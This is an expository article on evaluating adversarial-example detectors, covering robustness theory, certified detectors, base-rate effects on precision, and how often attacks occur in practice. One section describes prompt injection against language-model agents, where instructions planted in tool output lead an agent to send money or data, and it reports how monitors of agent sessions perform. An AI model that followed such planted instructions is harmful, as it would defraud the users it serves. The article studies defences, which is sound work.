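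Error-correcting codes follow the same logic. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one, because detection only requires establishing that something is wrong.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an image if any other image within $\epsilon/2$ of it gets a different label, but it may reject more clean images. Both proofs require a measure of distance in which a direct route is never longer than a detour. The $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ norms meet this requirement, but the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of neighbouring pixels that an attacker changes, does not.

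The search is the main weakness of the argument. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a range of 4 steps in either direction contains up to $9^{3072}$ images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Smarter searches are still far too slow in general. The theorem therefore does not turn a fast detector into a usable classifier, and detection may still be easier in practice.

Tramèr considers this unlikely to help much with current methods, because the construction needs no extra training data and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can produce classifiers that get every training image right under attack but still fail on many new images. Tramèr acknowledges, however, that nobody knows whether more computation could make classifiers more robust without more data.

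### What the published results would imply

The theorem can be used to check whether a detector's results are plausible. The share of images on which the whole system is robust is at least 100% minus the detector's FPR, the share of attacks it misses and the error rate of the classifier it protects. One CIFAR-10 detector in Tramèr's survey had an FPR of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and protected a classifier with an error rate of 5%, which implies robustness on at least 56% of images. The best robust classifier at half the distance was robust on 10%. The detector's inventors had tested it against aware attackers, but the attacks they used were probably too weak.

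Tramèr made this comparison for 14 published detectors. The results of 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, including these six:

| Detector | Dataset | Distance $\epsilon$ | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 ($L_\infty$) | at least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | 4.2 ($L_2$) | at least 99% | 72% |
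| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ($L_2$) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 ($L_\infty$) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.0 ($L_2$) | at least 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 ($L_\infty$) | at least 76% | 30% |

Most of these results came from fixed attacks, but Tramèr read them as if they held for the worst possible attack. The table therefore shows how implausible it is that the same rates would hold against every attack within the stated distance. The inventors' original measurements may still be correct.

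Detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees of robustness fit the theorem closely. In 2021, the best such classifier that Tramèr considered was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at an $L_\infty$ distance of 4/255, and a detector with a guarantee was robust on 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

### A detector trained against aware attackers

Recent tests against aware attackers give much more modest results. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, on images that attack both networks. The detector raises an alarm if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's label. The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, a collection of larger photographs in ten classes, and counted only images that fooled the classifier:

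| Dataset | AUROC, $L_\infty$ attack | TPR at 1% FPR, $L_\infty$ attack | AUROC, $L_2$ attack | TPR at 1% FPR, $L_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.1% | 21.5% | 64.5% | 1.4% |
| SVHN | 80.8% | 24.8% | 71.5% | 1.6% |
| STL-10 | 79.9% | 29.0% | 87.9% | 47.2% |

Random scores would give a TPR of 1% at this FPR, so the $L_2$ attack made the verifier almost useless on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The verifier had trained only on $L_\infty$ perturbations of at most 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, that limit allows an $L_2$ size of up to about 1.7, while the $L_2$ attack could go up to 3. On a 96-by-96 STL-10 photograph, it allows up to 5.2, which may explain why the verifier performed better there.

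The CIFAR-10 result easily passes Tramèr's plausibility check. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector missed about 61% of the $L_\infty$ attacks, and the classifier had a 7% error rate. Together these figures imply robustness on at least 27% of images, and the best classifiers of 2021 already reached about 79% at half the distance.

### Detectors with a guarantee

A certified detector comes with a proof that it catches every successful attack up to a stated perturbation size. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases such a proof on the margin, which is the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. The proof also requires the network's Lipschitz constant $L$. Moving the image by an $L_2$ distance of $d$ moves the network's outputs by at most $Ld$.

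To change the label, a perturbation must first use up the clean image's margin $q(x)$ and then build a margin $q(\hat{x})$ for the wrong class. For a perturbation $\delta$, this gives

$$q(x)+q(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ allows for one class's score falling while the other's rises. Since $q(x)$ is never negative, an attack of size at most $\epsilon$ cannot produce a margin above $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$. The detector therefore raises an alarm for every image with a margin below this value. With $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the threshold is about 0.71. The guarantee holds regardless of how the attacker made the image or what the attacker knows.

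The proof does not limit false alarms, so even a detector that rejected every image would satisfy it. The detector also flags clean images with small margins, and it flags more of them as $\epsilon$ grows. Zhang and colleagues tested the full guarantee on SortNet, a network whose design keeps $L$ at 1 or below. On CIFAR-10, the FPR was 10.5% for $\epsilon = 0.1$, 31.5% for 0.3, 58.5% for 0.5 and 95.0% for 1.0. The paper's discussion section gives 35% to 41% for the fully certified detector at 0.5, but in the results these figures are for two versions that only estimate $L$.

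Ordinary networks need such an estimate, because nobody can compute a useful value of $L$ for them. Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each image from how the margin changes nearby. The guarantee then covers only those adversarial images for which the estimate is high enough. One of their two versions had these results against unaware attackers:

| Network and dataset | $\epsilon$ | TPR | FPR | Attacks covered by the guarantee |
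|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.7% | 9.4% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.8% | 53.5% | 76.3% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 77.5% |

Checking whether the guarantee covers a particular attack requires the clean original image. Researchers have that image in a test, but the operator of a working system does not. The last column therefore describes a set of test images and can't be used to certify a new one.

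Against the researchers' aware attacker, this version still caught every successful attack on CIFAR-10 and at least 97.2% on ImageNet, but the share covered by the guarantee fell to between 5% and 33%. A more cautious estimate of $L$ brought that share back up to between 67.5% and 99%, but it required more computation and, in the unaware tests, raised the false alarm rate by up to 7.3 percentage points. The attacker tried to make the wrong label's margin as large as possible but did not try to lower the estimate of $L$, so a stronger attack might get more images through.

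The guarantee also covers only small perturbations. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, even the one-step shift from the panda example has an $L_2$ size of about 1.5, more than the largest $\epsilon$ in the ImageNet tests. For $L_\infty$ perturbations on CIFAR-10, the FPR was 80% at a limit of only 1.5/255. Patches need a different kind of proof. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes detectors that check clean images in advance and certify those for which every harmful patched version would trigger a warning, leaving the rest without a guarantee.

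A more robust classifier makes the margin-based detector more useful. After Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained the VGG16 network, the FPR at $\epsilon = 0.5$ fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, while the TPR stayed above 99%. This fits Tramèr's result that robust classification and robust detection improve together, but the detector still flags almost one clean image in three.

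## Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

A detector that flags one clean image in three is hard to use if most images are clean, but even a false positive rate of 1% can produce a hundred false alarms for every real one. The ratio depends on the base rate, which is the share of images that are adversarial. Researchers choose that rate when they assemble a test set, whereas the operator of a working system can't control which images arrive.

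### Counting the alarms

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 1%, about what dropout uncertainty achieved against two weak attacks on MNIST in Carlini and Wagner's retest. If it checks a million images and 100 of them are adversarial, it catches 96 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean images, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 96 of the 10,095 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.95%. A person who checked every alarm would look at about 105 images for each attack found.

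Now suppose that half of the million images are adversarial. The same detector raises 480,000 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones, so its precision is 99%. Its TPR and FPR are the same as before, but there are far more attacks to detect and far fewer clean images that could trigger false alarms.

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. The probability that an image is adversarial, given that it triggered an alarm, is

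$$P(\text{adversarial}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{adversarial})\;P(\text{adversarial})}{P(\text{alarm})}$$

The left side is the precision. On the right, $P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{adversarial})$ is the TPR and $P(\text{adversarial})$ is the base rate $p$. An alarm can arise in two ways. A random image is adversarial and triggers an alarm with probability $p\cdot\text{TPR}$, and it is clean and triggers one with probability $(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$. The sum of the two is $P(\text{alarm})$, so

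$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

The table applies this formula to the same detector and to a much weaker one, Carlini and Wagner's version of the middle-layer network, which had a TPR of 81% and an FPR of 28% on CIFAR-10. The base rates are only examples, since real ones are hard to establish.

| Base rate | Precision, 96% TPR and 1% FPR | False alarms per correct one | Precision, 81% TPR and 28% FPR | False alarms per correct one |
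|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 0.01 | 74.3% | 0.35 |
| 1% | 49.2% | 1.0 | 2.8% | 34 |
| 0.1% | 8.8% | 10 | 0.29% | 345 |
| 0.01% | 0.95% | 104 | 0.029% | 3,456 |

When half the test images are attacks, even the weaker detector is right in about three alarms out of four. When one image in a hundred is an attack, about half of the better detector's alarms are false. At one attack in a thousand images, only 8.8% of its alarms are correct, and a further tenfold drop in the base rate cuts that share almost tenfold.

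An alarm with a precision of 0.95% still carries information. Dividing the probability of an attack by the probability of a clean image gives the odds, and in this form Bayes' theorem becomes a multiplication:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

An alarm from the better detector multiplies the odds that an image is adversarial by 96, and an alarm from the weaker detector by about 2.9. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and an alarm from the better detector raises them to about 1 to 104. The image is then far more likely to be adversarial than a random one, but it is still probably clean.

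Images that raise no alarm in the same situation are almost always clean, largely because attacks are rare. Even without a detector, only one image in 10,000 would be adversarial. The better detector misses 4 of the 100 attacks in a million images, so about one unflagged image in 250,000 is adversarial. Overall accuracy is not a useful guide either. The better detector classifies 99.0% of the million images correctly, while a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.99% of them.

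### How low the false positive rate must be

The formula can be turned around to find the largest FPR that still allows a wanted precision $q$. Requiring the precision to be at least $q$ and rearranging gives

$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

For a precision of one half, the middle fraction is 1. If $p$ is small, $1-p$ is also nearly 1, so the condition becomes simply

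$$\text{FPR} \lesssim p\cdot\text{TPR}$$

In other words, most alarms are correct only if the detector flags clean images less often than attacks occur and get caught. With a TPR of 96%, the limits are as follows:

| Base rate | Largest FPR for 50% precision | For 90% precision | For 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 10.7% | 0.97% |
| 1% | 0.97% | 0.11% | 0.0098% |
| 0.1% | 0.096% | 0.011% | 0.00097% |
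| 0.01% | 0.0096% | 0.0011% | 0.000097% |

If 0.01% of images are adversarial, a detector can raise at most one false alarm per about 10,400 clean images for half of its alarms to be correct. For 99% of them to be correct, it can raise only about one per million.

Raising the TPR does little to offset a high FPR. If the detector from the first example caught all 100 attacks instead of 96, its precision would rise only from 0.95% to 0.99%. Cutting its FPR from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise its precision to 8.8%. Because the TPR cannot exceed 100%, a detector that already catches most attacks can improve its precision much further only by lowering its FPR.

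For this reason, a stricter threshold can improve precision even though it misses more attacks. On CIFAR-10, feature squeezing caught 84.5% of successful attacks at an FPR of 4.9%, and 61.9% at an FPR of 1.28%. An alarm multiplied the odds that an image was an attack by 17 at the looser threshold and by 48 at the stricter one. But with one attack in 10,000 images, precision would be only about 0.5% even at the stricter threshold.

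Some published false positive rates are much lower. The four combined detectors of Sivamani and colleagues had a false positive rate of at most 0.12% on CIFAR-10 and caught 97.5% of fast gradient sign images. At that rate, their precision would be 89% if one image in 100 were an attack, but only 7.5% if one in 10,000 were. Both figures assume that attackers would use the large perturbations the detectors were trained on.

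### What the AUROC and AUPR leave out

The AUROC is the same at every base rate, so it cannot show this problem, and it gives almost no weight to the thresholds that are usable when attacks are rare. At a base rate of 0.01%, precision can exceed one half only where the FPR is below about 0.01%. This part of the ROC curve takes up one ten-thousandth of the plot's width, so it can contribute at most 0.01 percentage points to the AUROC. Two detectors could have the same AUROC, as a percentage to one decimal place, even if one caught most attacks in this range and the other caught none.

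Suppose a detector gives 1% of clean images more suspicious scores than every adversarial image, and gives the other 99% less suspicious scores than every adversarial image. Its AUROC is then 99%, because the adversarial image has the more suspicious score in 99% of pairs of one clean and one adversarial image. But any threshold that catches an attack also flags that 1% of clean images. If 100 of a million images are attacks, there are at least 9,999 false alarms, and the precision is at most 0.99%.

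The ROC plot also shows why good precision is easier to get on a half-and-half test set than when attacks are rare. All points with the same precision lie on a straight line through the corner where the TPR and FPR are both zero. For a precision of one half, the slope of this line is $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the base rate. On a half-and-half test set the slope is 1, which is the diagonal that random guessing produces, so every detector that beats guessing has a precision above one half. At a base rate of 0.01%, the slope is 9,999, so the ROC curve has to rise almost vertically to get above the line.

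If scores follow bell curves, as assumed earlier, a detector would need an AUROC of about 99.7% to catch half the attacks with a precision of one half at this base rate. A detector with an AUROC of 90%, which is excellent on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, could reach that precision only with a threshold so strict that it caught about one attack in 30,000. These figures show only the rough scale of the problem, because real scores may not follow bell curves, especially at the extremes that matter here.

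The AUPR reflects only the base rate of the test set. For the hypothetical detector with an AUROC of 99%, the AUPR is about 95% on a large test set in which half the images are adversarial, and 0.5% when one image in 10,000 is. Reporting the 95% would not show the effect of rare attacks, even though the AUPR is sensitive to it.

There is no need to assemble a test set with one attack in 10,000 images to find the lower figure. The TPR and FPR at each threshold are enough, because the precision formula accepts any base rate. If the threshold moves from strict to loose in steps numbered $k$, the AUPR at base rate $p$ is

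$$\text{AUPR}(p) = \sum_k\left(\text{TPR}_k-\text{TPR}_{k-1}\right)\cdot\text{precision}_k(p)$$

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) used this weighted version in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. In an earlier version of the study, they discarded attacks until the test set had the desired base rate, which made one detector's uncertainty interval almost two and a half times as wide. They also reported the AUROC, because other researchers have questioned whether the AUPR is generally the better measure for unbalanced data.

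The same problem affects detectors of AI-generated images. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of such methods, warns that accuracy and the area under the curve can stay high while a system makes more false allegations than correct detections. It recommends reporting results at the low false positive rates that practical use requires, and letting the detector abstain when it has too little evidence.

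### The mixes in the early tests

The early papers on adversarial images tested their detectors on mixes in which attacks were common. The last two columns of this table give the precision that the two detectors from the first table would have on each mix:

| Test | Adversarial share | Precision, 96% TPR and 1% FPR | Precision, 81% TPR and 28% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | 50% | 99.0% | 74.3% |
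| Metzen and colleagues | 50% | 99.0% | 74.3% |
| Li and Li, L-BFGS images | 29% | 97.5% | 53.6% |
| Li and Li, evolved images | 50% | 99.0% | 74.3% |
| Li and Li, DeepFool images | 50% | 99.0% | 74.3% |
| Feinman and colleagues | 33% | 98.0% | 59.1% |

Most of even the weaker detector's alarms would be correct on each of these mixes. Such a test alone would not show that more than 99.9% of the same detector's alarms could be false in a system where one image in 10,000 is adversarial.

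The even mixes result from how researchers make the images. Metzen and colleagues attacked every test image and pooled the results with the originals, which doubled the test set. Li and Li also used equal numbers of adversarial and original images in two of their three tests. Feinman and colleagues added a noisy copy of each image to the harmless ones, so a third of the images were adversarial.

These mixes are a sensible way to measure the TPR and the FPR, since the TPR needs many adversarial images and the FPR needs many clean ones. But an accuracy, precision or AUPR from such a test can mislead readers who take it as a forecast for a system with few attacks. Feinman and colleagues avoided part of this problem by reporting only the AUROC, while Metzen and colleagues reported the accuracy. If one of their detectors had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, its accuracy would be 90% at every base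 rate, but its precision would fall from 90% on their test set to 0.09% with one attack in 10,000 images.

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the AUPR as well as the AUROC, partly because they were concerned about "greatly differing base rates." On CIFAR-10, the whitened-pixel detector had an AUPR of 91.2% against the iterative attack, close to its AUROC of 92.8%. But they gave the AUPR of a random detector as 50%, so half of the test images were adversarial. Because the AUPR depends on the base rate, this result doesn't show how well the detector would perform when attacks are rare.

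### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers had encountered the same base-rate problem nearly two decades earlier. An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit how useful such a system can be. Axelsson published an extended version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, in 2000.

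The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson gives the example of a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

To apply the idea to computers, Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations and users, a few servers and one security officer who also had other duties. The argument then rests on these assumptions:

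- The computers write 1,000,000 log entries a day.
- Two people a day try to break in.
- Each attempt leaves traces in ten log entries, a figure that Axelsson took from an earlier study of real logs.
- At least about half of the alarms must be correct, or the security officer will stop paying attention.

Twenty of the million entries therefore belong to intrusions, which is a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Axelsson treated ten entries as one event, so the system judges 100,000 events a day and two of them are intrusions. The precision then depends on the error rates as follows:

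| TPR | FPR | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | about 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | about 2% |

Axelsson concluded that the system needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 events. The rule from the inverse formula gives almost the same answer, since $p\cdot\text{TPR}$ is 1.4 in 100,000 when the TPR is 70%. The TPR matters little by comparison. In the table, missing 30% of the intrusions lowers the precision by only eight percentage points.

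The assumption about the security officer had the least direct evidence. Nobody had run experiments on how many false alarms people tolerate in intrusion detection, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. In Axelsson's reading, most operators would stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms were false. The base rate was also an estimate, and Axelsson called for measurements to replace it in both versions of the paper. If each intrusion affected only one log entry, the base rate per entry would be ten times lower and the requirement ten times stricter.

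In 1999, Axelsson doubted that any existing kind of system could reach the required FPR while catching at least half of the intrusions. The 2000 version compared this requirement with published tests and found mixed results. Systems that look for unusual behaviour had FPRs at least ten times too high. Some systems that look for known signs of particular attacks came close to the required FPR, but Axelsson cautioned that their test traffic resembled the traffic used to develop them. At ten times the required FPR, about one alarm in ten would be correct, and at a thousand times, about one in a thousand.

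Like intrusion detectors, detectors for adversarial images look either for anything unusual, as kernel density estimation does, or for traces of known attacks, as networks trained on labelled attacks do. Axelsson's formula applies to images too, but his numbers do not, because an image classifier may see attacks more or less often than a computer network in 1999 saw intrusions. Axelsson also remarked that a site where intrusions made up 30% or more of all activity would have a serious problem. In tests of the early image detectors, about 30% to 50% of the images were adversarial.

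### Detectors of hijacked agents in 2026

Researchers still often test detectors on unrealistic mixes of attacks and harmless inputs. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for language-model agents, which are programs that carry out a user's tasks by calling tools such as an e-mail client or a payment service. An attacker can plant instructions in the text that a tool returns to make the agent, for instance, send money or data. The detectors use a record of the tool calls to classify a session as hijacked or not. In the tests that mixed harmless and abnormal sessions, 16% to 86% of the sessions contained attacks or other anomalies, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

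The researchers then trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a public collection of artificial sessions, and calculated what would happen if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions. They set each threshold so that the detector caught 80% of the attacks in the training data, and measured the TPR and FPR on separate sessions:

| What the detector uses | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Precision at 2% | Alarms per 1,000 sessions |
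|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour | 83.0% | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Behaviour and choice of tools | 87.9% | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Behaviour and order of tool calls | 93.6% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Full text of the session | 99.9% | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |

The detector that combined behaviour with the choice of tools had an AUROC of 0.879, which is good on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. At a base rate of 2%, its precision was 7.6%, so it raised about 12 false alarms for each correct one. If one session in a thousand were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%.

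The full-text detector raised no false alarms on the test sessions, but it had mostly learned the wording that the generating program used for each kind of session. The token "2026", for example, occurred in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and in fewer than 5% of the hijacked ones. On recorded sessions from another collection, AgentDojo, the detector's AUROC was 52%, hardly better than guessing. The whitened-pixel detector's perfect score on MNIST similarly came from a feature of the dataset, the empty borders around the digits.

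AgentDojo also provided a clear case of two nearly equal AUROCs with very different precision. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published set of instructions that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. They ran it with two models and used its own rule for raising an alarm:

| Model | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
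| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.0% | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.4% | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The AUROCs differ by less than half a percentage point, but precision is more than three times as high with Claude Sonnet 5.5. That advantage did not hold on AgentDrift, where the same model flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions and its precision at a base rate of 2% fell to 5.4%.

The 2% is an assumption, as Axelsson's base rate was, and none of the attackers in these tests adapted to the detectors. The results also come from text records and say nothing about how well any image detector works. They do expose a weakness in the usual way of applying the precision formula, which treats the FPR as a fixed property of the detector. The FPR is really an average over different kinds of harmless input:

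$$\text{FPR} = \sum_i s_i\cdot\text{FPR}_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of harmless inputs that are of kind $i$, and $\text{FPR}_i$ is the detector's false positive rate on that kind. The detector with the AUROC of 87.9% flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions, but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless test sessions, which gives the overall FPR of about 19%. At a base rate of 2%, the detector's precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

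Image detectors vary in the same way. Half of Feinman and colleagues' harmless images were noisy, a share that few real image collections would match. SAEgis had its threshold set on medical images for an FPR of 2%, but in its worst test it raised alarms on 22 of 100 clean photographs. If one photograph in a thousand were adversarial and SAEgis caught all of them, its precision would be 4.8% at the intended FPR of 2% and 0.45% at the measured 22%.

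## How common attacks are and what a false alarm costs

The base rates in the earlier calculations were examples, not estimates of how common attacks are. Whether low precision matters also depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed attack.

### Adversarial images on social media

One of the few counts of adversarial images in real use comes from *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019), a study of pornographic advertisements that spammers had distorted to get past the filters of Chinese social networks. In 2018, the researchers collected 4,042,698 images from the forum site Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo. They searched them with a program called Malèna, which works in four steps:

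1. It keeps only images with text or a QR code, because an advertisement has to tell people where to go.
2. It finds the people in each image and cuts them out.
3. A neural network judges each cut-out separately. Advertisers cannot disguise every part of the picture without losing their audience, so at least one part usually remains recognisable.
4. It runs four existing filters, including Google's and Baidu's, and counts the image only if at least one of them misses it.

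The researchers also did a smaller study of popular tweets. They found these numbers of adversarial images:

| Source | Images | Adversarial images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | 228,810 | 958 | 0.42%, or 1 in 239 |
| Tieba | 3,813,888 | 3,395 | 0.089%, or 1 in 1,123 |
| Twitter | about 80,000 | 6 | 0.0075%, or 1 in 13,000 |

Attacks were rare on all three sites, but the highest rate was 56 times the lowest. Yuan and colleagues think strict censorship gives advertisers in China more reason to disguise their images. The samples came from places that attract spam, such as the 63 most active Tieba forums and the comments on popular Weibo accounts, so the rates among all uploads may have been lower.

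The counts are also uncertain because Malèna makes mistakes. On a test set of 250 adversarial and 250 other images, it had a precision of 91% and a TPR of 85%. That precision is a poor guide to its precision in the main search, where adversarial images were far rarer. Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 other test images, or 8.4%. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 340,000 of the collected images, but it flagged only 4,353 in total, so its FPR there must have been much lower.

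People can easily see the changes in these images, unlike those in the early detection papers. Spammers had added noise to 49% of the images, covered parts of 35% and rotated 25%. Yuan and colleagues searched all their finds for images with barely visible perturbations that got past all four filters, and found none. To check that Malèna could detect such images, they made 200 with the Carlini-Wagner attack. One of the existing filters let all 200 through, while Malèna caught 196.

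The count for barely visible perturbations is therefore zero in about four million images. Even if one image in 1.3 million had such a perturbation, a random sample of four million would contain none about 5% of the time. The result covers only pornographic images on two websites in 2018. Since none of the attacks found were barely visible, the measured base rates and the early detectors' published TPRs describe different kinds of attack. Yuan and colleagues expected existing defences to do even worse on the visibly distorted images.

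### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or an attacker who used gradients, which most of the attacks in the early papers rely on. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their work for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector.

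Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose neural network detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the network's output was uncertain for roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades. They also published screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

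A larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also found mostly simple tricks. It examined 6,000 real phishing pages that had evaded image-based detectors. For the four detectors that look at logos, 35% to 76% of the missed pages had visible differences, such as a missing logo, new colours or capital letters. Some just showed an outdated logo.

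The other missed pages had logos very similar to the real ones, and many had similarity scores just below the detector's threshold. Ji and colleagues thought this could be a sign of adversarial manipulation. This is weak evidence, because such a detector misses a page for its logo only when the similarity score is below the threshold. For one detector with a threshold of 0.83, "just below" also included scores as low as 0.6. Nor can we estimate a base rate from the study, since all 6,000 pages were phishing pages.

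The lack of known cases does not prove that such attacks never happen, because a successful attack with an invisible perturbation may go unnoticed. When Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients, they answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases described as real-world attacks and noted that academics without malicious intent had carried out some of them. None of these studies measured what share of a working classifier's inputs have barely visible adversarial perturbations.

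There are also economic reasons to expect few of them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attacks by the restrictions on what the attacker can submit and looked for a realistic example of each:

| Restriction on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| The result must look identical to a given original | No convincing example found |
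| It must keep the content of a given original | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| It must not look suspicious to a person | Fooling face recognition while guards are watching |
| It must contain a certain kind of content | Spam, or prohibited pictures on social media |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Most early detectors were tested on the first kind of attack. In the other settings, attackers can make larger changes. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, for example, will accept a cropped picture. Attackers often also have an easier way to cause the same harm. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Someone who alters a cheque so that a bank's machine reads a larger amount gains little, because the bank will reverse the payment once an employee looks at the image.

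Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no perturbation. The attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes about 20 attempts on average if its error rate is 5%. A detector that looks for traces of tampering cannot recognise such an image, because nobody has tampered with it.

### The attacker chooses the base rate

Attackers can respond to a weak detector by attacking more often, whereas a disease does not become more common because a hospital has a poor test for it. Attackers can also concentrate their attacks in a short period. Suppose a site receives a million clean images a day and an attacker uploads 10,000 adversarial ones on a single day of the year. The base rate is about 1% on that day and zero on every other day, so the yearly average of 0.003% is not the rate on any actual day.

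On Tieba, two advertising campaigns produced 2,111 of the 3,395 adversarial images, or 62%. The larger one ran from April to July 2018 and used 1,314 accounts. Without its 1,325 images, the base rate on Tieba would have been about 1 in 1,840 instead of 1 in 1,123.

The base rate also depends on what is counted. Yuan and colleagues counted each distinct image once, but spammers had posted one of them 4,171 times, so the rate among all posts could be quite different. Attacks were also concentrated in certain accounts. About a third of the Tieba accounts that posted adversarial images posted more than five of them. An image from such an account is much more likely to be adversarial than a random upload.

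A detector's position in a larger system also affects the mix of inputs it receives. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as a series of layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, and few events reach the last one, where deep learning is most useful.

An operator can use these differences to check only the inputs where an attack is likely or would do the most harm. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) suggest this for fraud that uses fake video and voice calls. They note that checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, can raise the effective base rate.

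Checking only the images used for high-value decisions could greatly increase the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose that 100 of a million images are adversarial, and that 80 of those 100 are among 10,000 images used for high-value decisions. The base rate is 0.01% overall but 0.8% in this group. A detector with a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 1% would have a precision of 0.95% if it checked every image. If it checked only the high-value group, it would raise about 176 alarms, of which 44% would be correct. However, the other 20 attacks would go unchecked, and attackers who learned about the policy might switch to the unchecked images.

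Since base rates are rarely known exactly, Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision for a plausible range of them. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 paper with Gilmer, made a similar point about choosing a classifier. He thought it usually unrealistic to assume that an attacker is never present or always present. In the paper, a classifier trained to resist attacks made more errors than an undefended one on clean images but fewer under attack. If all errors are treated as equally harmful, it was the better choice only when attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, which is 17 times the share of adversarial images on Weibo.

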